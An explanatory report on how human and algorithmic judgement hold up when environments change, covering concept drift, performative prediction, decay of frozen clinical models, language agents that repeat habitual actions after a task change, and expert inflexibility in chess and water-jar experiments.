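# How well human and algorithmic judgement hold up when the environment changes

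## What it means for judgement to face a changing environment

People and algorithms both learn to judge from past cases. A loan officer who has dealt with hundreds of borrowers develops a sense of who repays, and a credit-scoring program fits a formula to the same borrowers' records. Both then apply what they learned to new applicants, which assumes that the new applicants resemble the old ones in the respects that matter. Psychologists, forecasters and computer scientists have all studied what happens when that assumption fails, mostly in separate literatures. They ask whether learning under fixed conditions makes a person or program brittle, meaning accurate under those conditions but much less accurate once they change. They also ask what allows a person or program to adjust.

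Judgement here means predicting or classifying something unknown from imperfect cues. A lender, for example, sees some cues, x, about each applicant (income, debts, past repayments, years in the job) and has to estimate an outcome, y (repayment or default). In this example, the environment is the process that produces the applicants and their true outcomes.

### What can change, and how fast

Two probabilities describe the lender's environment. P(x) is how often each sort of applicant turns up, and P(y|x) is how often applicants with given cues default. Suppose the bank opens a branch beside a university, and more applicants are now young, with short credit histories. If students with given cues default as often as before, P(x) has changed but P(y|x) has not. If a large local employer gets into trouble, applicants may look the same on paper, with the same salaries and years in the job, but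 default more often, which means P(y|x) has changed. A recession usually changes both probabilities.

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a judge learned from and later cases. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) use "concept drift" almost as broadly, for any change over time in the joint distribution of x and y. This report uses the term in its narrower sense, a change over time in P(y|x), because that change matters most for judgement. Cerqueira and colleagues also note that a change in P(x) shows up in the inputs, such as loan applications, whereas a change in P(y|x) typically shows up only in outcomes, and a loan may take a year to go bad.

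According to *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026), a change in P(y|x) typically calls for retraining, while a change in P(x) only sometimes does. If the bank's formula is right for every sort of applicant, it stays right when the mix changes. But if the bank fitted it almost entirely to salaried workers, it may have been wrong about students all along, and the new branch exposes the error.

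Changes also differ in their timing. In abrupt change, one regime (a period during which the environment's rules stay the same) gives way to another at a single change point, as when a law caps interest rates from 1 January. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes gradual from incremental change. In gradual change, the old and new rules coexist for a while, and a growing share of cases follows the new one. In incremental change, a single rule shifts slightly at each step. In recurring change, an old regime returns after an interval. The standard example is public transport, which alternates between weekday and weekend patterns. Recurring change raises a problem that the other types do not, because a judge who has discarded the weekday rule by Sunday must learn it again on Monday.

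### Judges who change what they judge

Lenders change their own environment when they act on predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it rates them as risky, which makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) adds the reverse case, in which a model predicts less risk, loans become cheaper, and some borrowers who used to look risky manage to repay. In the records, this looks like a change in P(y|x). Predictions can also be self-defeating, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) discusses these alongside self-fulfilling ones.

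A toy example from Perdomo and colleagues shows what retraining does when predictions affect outcomes. A cue x takes the value +1 or −1, and the outcome y equals 1 with probability ½ + μx + εθx, where θ is the weight that the model in use gives to the cue and ε is the strength of the feedback. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. A model trained before anyone acts on its predictions learns a weight of 0.2. Once the model is in use, the true weight becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.22. Retraining moves the model's weight to 0.22, which moves the true weight to 0.222, and the process settles at μ/(1 − ε), about 0.2222. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail to converge, for instance when the environment reacts too strongly to the model. Even when retraining converges, as it does here, it may not reach the most accurate model. The weight with the smallest error in this example is μ/(1 − 2ε)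 = 0.25, because a larger weight makes the outcome itself more predictable.

Misleading feedback can convince a judge that a worthless skill works. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe a New York physician in the early twentieth century who diagnosed typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. His forecasts always came true because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. Hogarth had earlier called such environments "wicked", meaning that feedback is poor, misleading or missing. The 2015 paper restates the idea by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

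The example of a personnel manager who selects candidates by a test applies to lending with little change. A lender who refuses everyone below a certain score never finds out how those people would have repaid. The pool of applicants may also change without the lender noticing. If the lender helps accepted borrowers with budgeting, the score looks more predictive than it is. Collecting more cases of the same sort may not solve any of these problems. People still commonly assume that the cases they learned from match the cases they will judge, partly because this is simple and partly because nobody quite knows how to correct for cases they never saw.

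Hogarth and colleagues point out that a kind environment with a lot of random error can be harder to predict than some wicked ones. They regard changing environments as probably wicked, but allow that one is kind if past experience reveals how it changes, as with the seasons. For example, a lender who has been through ten Decembers has learned from seasonal change, but has no such experience to draw on in her first recession.

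### One surprise settles very little

Noise is random variation in outcomes while the environment's rules stay the same. When a borrower who looked reliable defaults, the default may be noise or the first sign that P(y|x) has changed, and it looks the same either way. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) makes the same point about algorithms, for which both noise and drift appear as previously unseen behaviour.

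Some invented numbers show how little a single case can settle. Say that applicants of a certain sort default 5% of the time, that after a turn for the worse they would default 20% of the time, and that the lender puts the chance that such a turn has already happened at 1%. One of them defaults. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 0.20/0.05 = 4, which gives 4 to 99, or about a 4% chance that the environment has changed. A second default in a row brings the figure to 14%, a third to 39% and a fourth to 72%. Had the lender started at 10% instead of 1%, the first default alone would have brought it to 31%. So the right reaction to a surprise depends on how noisy outcomes are and on how often the environment changes, neither of which the surprise itself reveals. (How far to move after each one is the problem of the learning rate, the share of the latest prediction error by which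 a learner moves its estimate.)

*Categorical Change* (Wismer, 2018) applies these distinctions from machine learning to experiments on how people learn categories. It separates expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of familiar cues, from unexpected uncertainty, which arises when observations differ so much from what was expected that the context itself seems to have changed. Even then, the cause may be persistent noise rather than a real change.

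Pooling several cases helps, but someone has to decide how many. Most automatic drift detectors compare one window, or stretch of recent cases, with another. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that the change a detector registers depends partly on where the windows fall. In their example, an average rises in small steps over a hundred time units. Practitioners often split such a series in the middle, but then neither half resembles the environment at the start or the end. Smaller windows react faster but are less steady. Gower-Winter and colleagues add that with real data, people usually cannot tell when the environment changed, so they cannot check whether an alarm was right. Laboratory studies are artificial, but they are worth taking seriously because the experimenter sets the change point.

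### Standing firm and updating

A judge can cope with a change in the environment either by using a rule that works both before and after it or by learning the new conditions.

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, give an example of each. The first is a program that beat champion human drivers in the racing simulator Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it in simulation against varied opponents, and it learned nothing further during races. That was enough because opponents differ from race to race while the physics, the controls and the aim stay the same. The second is a health app that decides when to send someone a prompt. People's needs and the technology both change within a few years, which changes how prompts affect them, so the designers have to keep updating the system.

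Under the first method, a single rule can be right throughout if only P(x) changes. But if applicants with the same cues default at 5% in one regime and 40% in the next, no fixed estimate based on those cues can be right in both. A fixed decision rule might still be right in both if the loan is worth making at either rate, or if the lender adds a cue that separates the regimes, such as the local unemployment figure. Such a rule is robust without being updated for the new regime.

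A learner can update passively, by adjusting a little after every case, or actively, by waiting until it detects a change and then relearning. Wismer reviewed the machine-learning work and reports that active methods tend to do better when changes are large and abrupt, and passive methods when change is slow, though passive methods can give outliers too much weight.

### Four measures

Accuracy averaged over a whole series hides most of how a judge responds to change. Four separate measures are more informative: accuracy before the change, how far it falls afterwards, recovery time (the number of cases a judge needs to regain a stated level of accuracy), and how often the judge reacts when nothing has changed.

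Haug et al. give formulas for the middle two, the drop and the recovery. The drop is the average error over the W cases from the change point onwards minus the average error over the W cases before it. Recovery ends at the first case where the error is back at or below the old average. One lucky guess can meet that criterion, and the error may stay above the old average if the new regime is harder. *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) describes a definition by Shaker and Hüllermeier that allows for a harder regime by ending recovery when performance passes 95% of the level attained on a stream containing only the new regime. Experiments with people use coarser versions of the same quantities. Wismer compares the last block of trials before a change with the first block after it, and that first block with the final one.

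Two hypothetical judges forecast monthly defaults per thousand loans. Month 4 contains a freak result, and the rules change at the start of month 7. Judge A always forecasts the previous month's figure, starting with 10, the figure for the month before the series began. Judge B forecasts 10 until three results in a row miss the forecast by five or more in the same direction, then switches to the average of those three.

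| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 10 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 21 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| A's forecast | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 21 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| B's forecast | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With W = 6, and with a needless reaction defined as a move of five or more in the forecast while the rules stay the same, the scores are these:

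| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error before the change | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Rise in average error after it | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Recovery time | 1 month | 3 months |
| Needless reactions | 2 | 0 |

B is better in quiet times and A is better after the change. Over the whole year A's errors add up to 30 and B's to 39, but A's lead depends on the length of the first regime. B's errors are smaller than A's by an average of one point a month before the change, and larger by a total of fifteen points over the second half of the year. If the first regime had lasted fifteen months with the same amount of noise, the two would have tied, and if it had lasted longer, B would have won.

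A person or algorithm can also do well on one measure by ignoring the others. Haug et al. observe that a drift detector can avoid missing any change by raising an alarm at every step, or avoid false alarms by never raising one.

### Two rival expectations

Psychologists were comparing people with algorithms long before anyone studied how the two compare after a change in the environment. The tradition goes back to Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' judgement with simple statistical rules. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* summarises a later review by William Grove and colleagues of 136 such comparisons in medicine and psychiatry. The algorithm did better in 63, the human expert did better in 8, and the two tied in 65. Many of the winning rules were little more than a count of the factors for and against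 a diagnosis. Part of their advantage is consistency. People given the same information twice often reach different conclusions, and a statistical model of an expert's own past decisions typically outperforms that expert. Based on this research, one would expect statistical rules to beat people generally.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer expects the performance of human and algorithmic judgement to depend on the environment. *Psychological AI* contrasts stable, well-defined problems such as chess and Go with ill-defined situations that can "change in unexpected ways". In the Kanebridge News interview *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, he calls this idea the "stable world principle". He says that complex algorithms do poorly on ill-defined problems, and that the human mind copes with uncertainty by picking out one or two important cues and ignoring the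 rest. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) say in *Heuristics* that uncertainty calls for simple rules that are "robust rather than optimal".

The main example in *Psychological AI* is Google Flu Trends, a program that estimated flu-related doctor visits from Google searches. According to the paper, engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries, and the model learned that flu is high in winter and low in summer. When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, the program underestimated visits for months. The engineers then raised the number of variables to about 160, after which the program overestimated visits in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. A simple rule that relied on the most recent data predicted flu substantially better.

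But that simple rule is also an algorithm, so the flu case is evidence against complex models trained on outdated data and doesn't show a person beating a machine. Gigerenzer's slides contrast complex models with simple ones. The popular claim that algorithms suit stable environments and people suit unstable ones goes further than his example. Behavioral Scientist acknowledges that most of the contests between people and algorithms in Meehl's tradition took place in stable environments, where no structural change could make the algorithm less accurate, and leaves open whether people do better elsewhere.

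The two expectations therefore conflict less than they seem to. They differ only when P(y|x) changes and both the person and the rule receive new outcomes. In that case, the rule should still do better if consistency matters most, provided that someone has built it to update, but the person may do better if the skill lies in dropping a cue that no longer predicts the outcome. Comparing a person who sees the new cases with a formula fixed years earlier cannot settle which expectation is right, because the comparison mostly measures the value of seeing the new cases.

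## Why algorithms trained on a fixed environment fail when it changes

Most predictive algorithms learn once and then stop. A developer collects past cases, each with its cues x and its known outcome y, and picks a type of formula with adjustable numbers in it (in a neural network, these are the weights). A training program then searches for the numbers that make the average error on those cases as small as possible:

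average error = (1/n) × Σ loss(prediction for case i, outcome of case i)

Here n is the number of cases and the loss is a penalty for being wrong. Statisticians call this way of choosing weights empirical risk minimisation. The developer checks the result on cases held back from the same period, then fixes the weights and puts the formula to use. The method works well while the environment stays the same, because the average error on many past cases is then close to the average error on future ones.

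Shuffling the dates of the cases wouldn't change the average error, so a cue that will keep working gets no more credit than one that happened to work during the years the developer sampled. Testing on the held-back cases won't reveal which cue will last, because the temporary cue works on them too. Adding the date as a cue seldom helps, because every case the formula will be used on is later than all the training cases.

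Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions instead of from recorded answers, has the same limitation, except that the program maximises average reward instead of minimising average error. Gazi and colleagues observe that it tends to succeed, as with the Gran Turismo program, when a program can practise at length and the environment barely changes afterwards.

### A lasting cue and a convenient one

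Suppose a lender has to decide on doubtful applications, half of which end in default. Two cues each point towards repayment or default. The first, the applicant's debts relative to income, is right 80% of the time and will stay that way. The second, whether the applicant works for the town's largest employer, is right 95% of the time until that employer gets into trouble, and 50% of the time afterwards, which is no better than a coin. The two cues err independently. Out of 1,000 applications, the expected counts are:

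| | In training | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 760 | 400 |
| Only the employer cue right | 190 | 100 |
| Only the debt cue right | 40 | 400 |
| Both cues wrong | 10 | 100 |

In training, the cues disagree on 230 applications, and the employer cue is right on 190 of them. The rule with the smallest error therefore follows the employer cue whenever the two disagree, which means it always follows that cue. This rule gets 950 applications right in training and 500 after the change. The debt cue alone would have got 800 right in both periods.

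After the change, a formula that outputs probabilities makes more mistakes, and its probabilities are also too extreme. When the cues agree, the training cases justify 99% confidence (760 out of 770), but the prediction is now right 80% of the time. When the cues conflict, the training cases justify 83% confidence in the employer cue, which is now right only 20% of the time.

More training cases from before the change would not help, however many were added, because they would only make the estimate of the employer cue's 95% accuracy more precise. Cases from after the change would help if there were enough of them. If they made up a share p of the training cases, the employer cue's accuracy in training would be 95 − 45p per cent, and the algorithm would switch to the debt cue once p passed one third.

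By the same arithmetic, relying on the employer cue still gives more right answers overall if fewer than a third of the applications that the lender will ever judge arrive after the change. Of the 45-point fall in accuracy, 30 points come from continuing to use a cue that has stopped working. The other 15 come from a drop in the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with these two cues, from 95% to 80%.

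### How much frozen models lose

Real examples of convenient cues are easy to find. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of research papers with "neural network attack" in the title, which used to belong mostly to computer security but later became more common in machine learning. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector that had learned features peculiar to particular hospitals and did much worse at some hospitals than at others.

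Yao and colleagues trained models on the earlier years of five datasets, then tested them on the later years and, for comparison, on held-back cases from the training years. The figures below are for models trained by ordinary error minimisation. They are percentages of correct answers, except in the row for deaths, which gives the AUC. This is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 50%.

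| Task | Years covered | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of pupils in American yearbook photos | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

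The losses run from 4 to almost 19 points. They don't show how common decay is, because Yao and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which performance dropped. The team also tried 13 training methods, several of them designed for shifting data, and none did consistently better than plain error minimisation. Accuracy did not always fall steadily. On the yearbook photos, models trained on pictures from before 1970 did better on those from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, so the time since training is only a rough guide to how much the environment has changed.

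In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) applied four standard types of model to each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, none of which had abrupt changes in the outcome. For each of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data, ending on a random date, and divided its error some time later by its error at the start. Performance still worsened over time in 91% of the combinations. Some models stayed stable for years, while others worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. On one dataset, a neural network began to lose accuracy after about a year, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate.

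Vela and colleagues call this "AI aging" and treat it as a phenomenon of its own, which changes in the data can trigger but not fully explain. That seems to go too far, because the expected error of a frozen formula depends only on its weights and the cases it is applied to. The weights are fixed, so if the formula does worse on average, the cases must have changed in some way that affects its accuracy. Vela and colleagues screened for abrupt changes in the outcome, but P(y|x) can change while the overall distribution of outcomes stays the same. In the lender's example, half of the applications end in default both before and after the employer's troubles. Their comparison of models is still informative, because it shows that the same change in the environment can badly reduce one formula's accuracy without affecting another's.

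Lazaridou and colleagues, cited by Yao and colleagues, found that language models are worse at predicting text written after their training period, and that the gap widens with time. The finding predates today's models, which often receive recent documents in their input.

### Clinical models after launch

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence, because they use prediction models for years and record what happens to patients. Kopanitsa followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their decision thresholds. All four had a lower AUC after the first six months than at validation. It fell from 0.82 to 0.78 for a model that warns of deteriorating patients, from 0.80 to 0.75 for a sepsis model, from 0.84 to 0.82 for a diagnostic aid and from 0.86 to 0.79 for a model based on scans.

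Calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies, worsened earlier and more consistently. The calibration slope, one measure of this, is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be and below 1 when they are too extreme, as the lender's were after the change. The slopes started close to 1 and ended at 0.71, 0.69, 0.85 and 0.89. In the first six months, the deterioration model's AUC fell by 0.01 while its slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, so a hospital that tracked only how well the model ranked patients would have noticed the problem late.

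Some of the apparent loss in performance may occur because staff use the systems' predictions to prevent the predicted outcomes. The deterioration model predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours and produced a list of patients for the ward team to review. If the team acts on a warning and the patient recovers on the ward, the warning counts as a false alarm. This could explain a drop at launch, but a decline that continues after month six is harder to explain this way unless staff relied on the list more and more.

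In the longest follow-up, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues trained models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on nearly 1.6 million operations. Accuracy and calibration worsened for all three outcomes, and most for readmission.

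Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model, which they updated whenever a detector signalled that calibration had worsened. The updates adjusted the model's predicted risks without retraining it. This restored both accuracy and calibration for readmission, but only calibration for death and pneumonia. One likely reason for the difference is that readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. A frozen model would then overestimate the risk and flag too many patients, which is easy to correct by lowering all its estimates.

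A model's accuracy can also fall more for some groups than for others, which an average does not show. The frozen pneumonia model lost more accuracy for Black patients than for White patients, and updating it for the population as a whole did not close the gap.

### Models that kept working

Other models have lost little performance without being updated. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), researchers in Hong Kong trained a separate model on data from each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the model trained on 2017 data. The model trained on 2013 data had the highest AUC, at 0.881.

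*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) describes a score that researchers froze in 2015 and applied to national surveys through 2023. Its AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, and its calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of 1. Its estimates of average risk were less consistently accurate, with about 18% fewer attempts than predicted in 2017 and 2% more in 2021.

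A model can still work when some of the relationships it was built on change. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) used an intensive care registry in Silesia, Poland, and found that 15 of 37 associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between earlier and later years, even after adjustment for other factors. Yet a model built on the earlier patients ranked the later ones by risk about as well as before, because some of the shifts offset one another. The model as a whole showed only what the study calls "level drift", in which just the overall risk changes and a single correction repairs the model. It did not show "structural drift", in which the model's weights are out of date.

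How well a model trained on old data predicts an outcome such as death in intensive care probably depends as much on the cues it uses as on the outcome itself. The model that lost 18 points of AUC in Wild-Time also predicted deaths in hospital, using codes for diagnoses and treatments. A failing organ is likely to be a sign of danger in any decade, but the way hospitals order tests and fill in forms can change with a new computer system.

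Two models from the same place can also fare differently. *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* (2026) applied two models from one online therapy service to data from its later years. The model for treatment completion still ranked patients only modestly well, about as well as before. The model for early dropout weakened until its probabilities were no more accurate than giving every patient the overall dropout rate.

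### Agents that carry on with the old task

The lender's training data contained no hint that the employer cue would fail, but language agents have been tested in situations where the model had the information it needed for the right decision throughout. Language agents are programs in which a language model picks one action after another, for instance clicking through an online shop. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents act on the task they have been given or just continue whatever the situation suggests. They used three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping).

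In the first test, the model received "xxxx" in place of the task description and was told that it could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, still acted in 81% of its responses in ALFWorld, 37% in ScienceWorld and 95% in WebShop. For example, an agent that has just picked up an object and walked to a cupboard tends to open the cupboard whether or not anyone has asked it to.

The second test measured whether training makes a model more likely to repeat a recorded action when the task changes. Liu and colleagues took a point in a recorded run, left the situation as it was, and swapped in a new task for which the recorded next action was wrong. If the recorded action was to choose a blue item, the new task might ask for a red one. They then counted how often the model still chose the recorded action. Most of their evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which an existing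 model learns to reproduce recorded actions. They fine-tuned seven models separately in each of three environments, and the recorded action became more frequent in 20 of the 21 cases. In ALFWorld, its share of responses rose from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, and from 6% to 55% for Ministral-8B.

Agents fail in this way because of the recordings they are trained on. An agent can predict that the next step is to buy the product by checking the product against the task, or by relying on the pattern that buying usually follows once all the options have been chosen. Both methods predict the same recorded action, so training to minimise error does not favour the first. Making the model restate the task did not fix this. After training on examples that began with such a restatement, Qwen3-8B correctly repeated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put one in a drawer.

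The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose makes the task matter during training. For each recorded response, the training program also computes how improbable that response would be if the task were a similar but different one. Let L be the average improbability (the negative log-likelihood) of the response under its real task, and L′ the same under the substitute. The ratio L′/L shows how far the prediction depends on the task. If it falls below its value at the start of training, the program adds a penalty:

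penalty = 0.3 × log(initial ratio / current ratio)

Suppose that L starts at 1.0 and L′ at 1.5, and training lowers them to 0.2 and 0.22. The model now predicts the response almost as well under the wrong task as under the real one. The ratio L′/L has fallen from 1.5 to 1.1, so the penalty is 0.3 × log(1.5/1.1), or about 0.09. The substitute task has to resemble the real one. Qwen3-8B's success rate in ScienceWorld was 25.4% without the remedy, 24.7% with random substitutes and 32.3% with similar ones. A random substitute may be so different from the real task that the response is already improbable under it, which leaves the model little to learn.

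Liu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on only one model, Qwen3-4B. Their remedy takes a different form there, with some of the responses that did badly also penalised under a similar task. In the table below, the middle columns show how often the model kept taking the old action after the task changed, and the last two show its success on types of task or product categories that were not in its training.

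| Environment | Old action, before training | Old action, ordinary training | Old action, with remedy | Success, ordinary training | Success, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 12.6% | 8.6% | 46.7% | 59.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 22.3% | 26.7% |
| WebShop | 10.0% | 34.8% | 28.4% | 70.4% | 74.5% |

Success rose by 12.7, 4.4 and 4.1 points. The first gain is much larger than the variation between training runs, but the ScienceWorld gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.9 points across three runs. With supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B gained 4.5 points in ALFWorld, 6.9 in ScienceWorld and 3.7 in WebShop, and the two other models tested, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also improved in every environment. The remedy reduces the habit, but in all three environments the model still kept to the old action more often than before reinforcement learning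 began.

### Is fixed training really to blame?

A model may do badly on new cases even if nothing has changed, because it had too little data and learned chance patterns in its sample. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026) may be an example. Researchers developed a model on 928 patients and tested it on 152 later ones, who did not differ detectably in the outcome or in any of the six cues. The calibration slope was 0.58, worse than any of Kopanitsa's systems, although a sample of 152 is too small to rule out a real change. Too little data cannot explain most of the losses described earlier. Yao and colleagues measured their losses against held-back cases from the training years, and a model trained on too little data would have done badly on those too. Kopanitsa's systems had slopes close to 1 at validation.

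Missing inputs are a stronger alternative explanation for the decline. In Kopanitsa's study, a growing share of input fields were empty when the model ran, especially those for recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. Calibration worsened most where missing or late inputs increased, while shifts in patient demographics had almost no association with the decline. These are correlations from four systems, so they don't prove that the gaps caused the decline. But if the gaps did cause it, the relation between a patient's condition and the outcome may not have changed, and the hospital should repair its data supply before retraining any model.

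Some changes are also impossible for any learner to anticipate. Davis and colleagues recount that in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, a sepsis model's alerts rose by 43% and the hospital temporarily switched the model off. Patient records from before 2020 could not have taught a model or a doctor what those patients would look like. Blaming the training method requires showing that a better rule could have been learned from the same data at the time.

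Liu and colleagues come closest to showing that the training data can already contain what is needed to make an algorithm less brittle. They used the same recorded runs as ordinary training, with substitute tasks drawn from the same pool, and still produced agents that coped better with new tasks. Part of the brittleness therefore came from minimising error alone. The clinical studies cannot show as much, because although updating a model with later cases may restore its accuracy, those cases did not exist when the developers trained it.

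The direct way to test whether the fixed environment itself is at fault is to train the same model in a more varied one. Liu and colleagues did this on a small scale, training Qwen3-8B on all three simulations together with about as much practice in each as before. The old action then made up 7.2% of responses in ALFWorld, about half the figure after training there alone, but 5.9% in ScienceWorld and 11.4% in WebShop, hardly any improvement. The mixture probably helped so little because, in each simulation, the recorded actions still suited both the task and the usual sequence of steps. This kind of variety does not show the model that a convenient cue is unreliable, because the model never meets cases in which following the cue leads to the wrong answer.

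## Whether long practice under fixed rules makes people inflexible

A fixed formula fails after the environment changes because nobody updates it with new cases. People keep learning for as long as they work, so if years under the same rules make them inflexible, the practice itself must somehow interfere with later learning.

According to most theories of skill, long practice under fixed rules could make people inflexible by making their responses automatic. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2007) reviews several of these theories. In the psychologist Gordon Logan's version, a beginner works out each problem by a slow general method, and every solved problem leaves a trace in memory. When a similar problem turns up, the person may remember an answer before the slow method produces one, and gives whichever answer comes first. Practice adds more traces, so the answer comes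 from memory more and more often. An experienced loan officer who sees a short credit history may think of refusal before she has weighed anything else. This saves time, but an outdated answer comes to mind just as quickly as a current one.

The first solution people find also affects where they look afterwards. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019) describes a study of chess players who had found one solution and said they were looking for a better one. Their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the features that mattered for the solution they already had. So people can sincerely search for an alternative and still not look at the evidence for it.

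The management scholar Erik Dane calls the result of long practice "cognitive entrenchment", which he defines as "a high level of stability in one's domain schemas" (quoted in Phan and Ngu, 2021, *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment*). A schema is a person's organised knowledge of a kind of situation, such as what a sound borrower looks like. According to Trinh, Dane thinks schemas become larger, more detailed and more accurate as a novice becomes an expert, and that constant use then makes them hard to change. Dane suggested that experts could stay flexible by working in parts of their field that keep changing, or by spending time on tasks outside it. Trinh reported in 2019 that nobody had tested either remedy.

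Other researchers explain inflexibility differently. Anders Ericsson, who studied elite performers, argued that people become inflexible when they stop practising deliberately and start performing a skill automatically. Trinh suspects that pressure to look competent keeps experts from trying anything new, and her small survey of healthcare professionals partly supported this. Phan and Ngu reply to Dane that keeping to what one knows can be sensible because it saves effort.

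The very best performers should be the most rigid if schemas simply harden as expertise grows, but among the least rigid if Ericsson is right, since they became the best by continuing to work on their skill.

### A familiar method that hides a better one

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar method keeps a person from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by having people measure out a given amount of water using jars of fixed sizes. In an invented example, someone with jars of 34, 15 and 4 litres can get 11 litres by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 15 litres once and 4 litres twice. Filling the 15-litre jar and pouring off 4 litres is much easier.

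Bilalić and colleagues describe an experiment in which Luchins gave people five problems that could all be solved by the same long method, then two that could also be solved by a short one. More than 80% missed the short method. When they were then given a problem that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a group that had skipped the first five problems. The experiment shows that a habit can form after only five problems, but it doesn't show whether years of practice make it worse.

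Bilalić and colleagues tested people with years of practice. They set up a chess position that White could win by "smothered mate", a trick in which the attacker gives up the queen to make an enemy piece block its own king's escape. Coaches teach it to all young players, so the participants needed no warm-up problems. Smothered mate took five moves, but the position also contained a less familiar win in three. The researchers asked 34 experts for the shortest win and set no time limit. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that smothered mate no longer worked but the three-move win still did. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second position.

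| Players | Standard deviations above the average rating | Found the short win, smothered mate available | Found the short win, smothered mate unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

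Masters who could see the smothered mate did about as well as Class B players who had no such distraction, and neighbouring groups showed a similar pattern. Bilalić and colleagues therefore estimated that the distraction lowered performance by about three standard deviations of skill. This estimate is rough because each group had only 6 to 11 players (the 18% is two masters and the 13% is one Class B player), but a second experiment with four other positions gave a similar one.

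This comparison is between different positions, so it does not mean that weaker players beat experts. When Bilalić and colleagues showed the original position to several players below candidate master, all of them missed the short win too.

All the players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. Those who failed to find one searched for a median of 8 or 9 seconds, about as long as those who succeeded. This counts against unwillingness as the explanation, at least in chess when no reputation is at stake. Experts also underestimate the effect. Twelve players who had seen both solutions guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the short win, but none did.

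The environment did not change in this experiment, however. The familiar method still worked, and the players had no sign that they could do better. Once it stopped working, every expert found the other solution. International masters took 23 seconds on average, and candidate masters took two minutes. A three-move win is not hard for such players, but the result suggests that experts are in more danger when a change makes their usual method second best than when it makes the method fail. For example, a lender whose old rule is still profitable has little reason to look for a better one.

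### Whether the strongest players escape

All six grandmasters found the short win, but six is a small group. The curve that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to the whole sample puts an average grandmaster's chance of finding it at only 64%.

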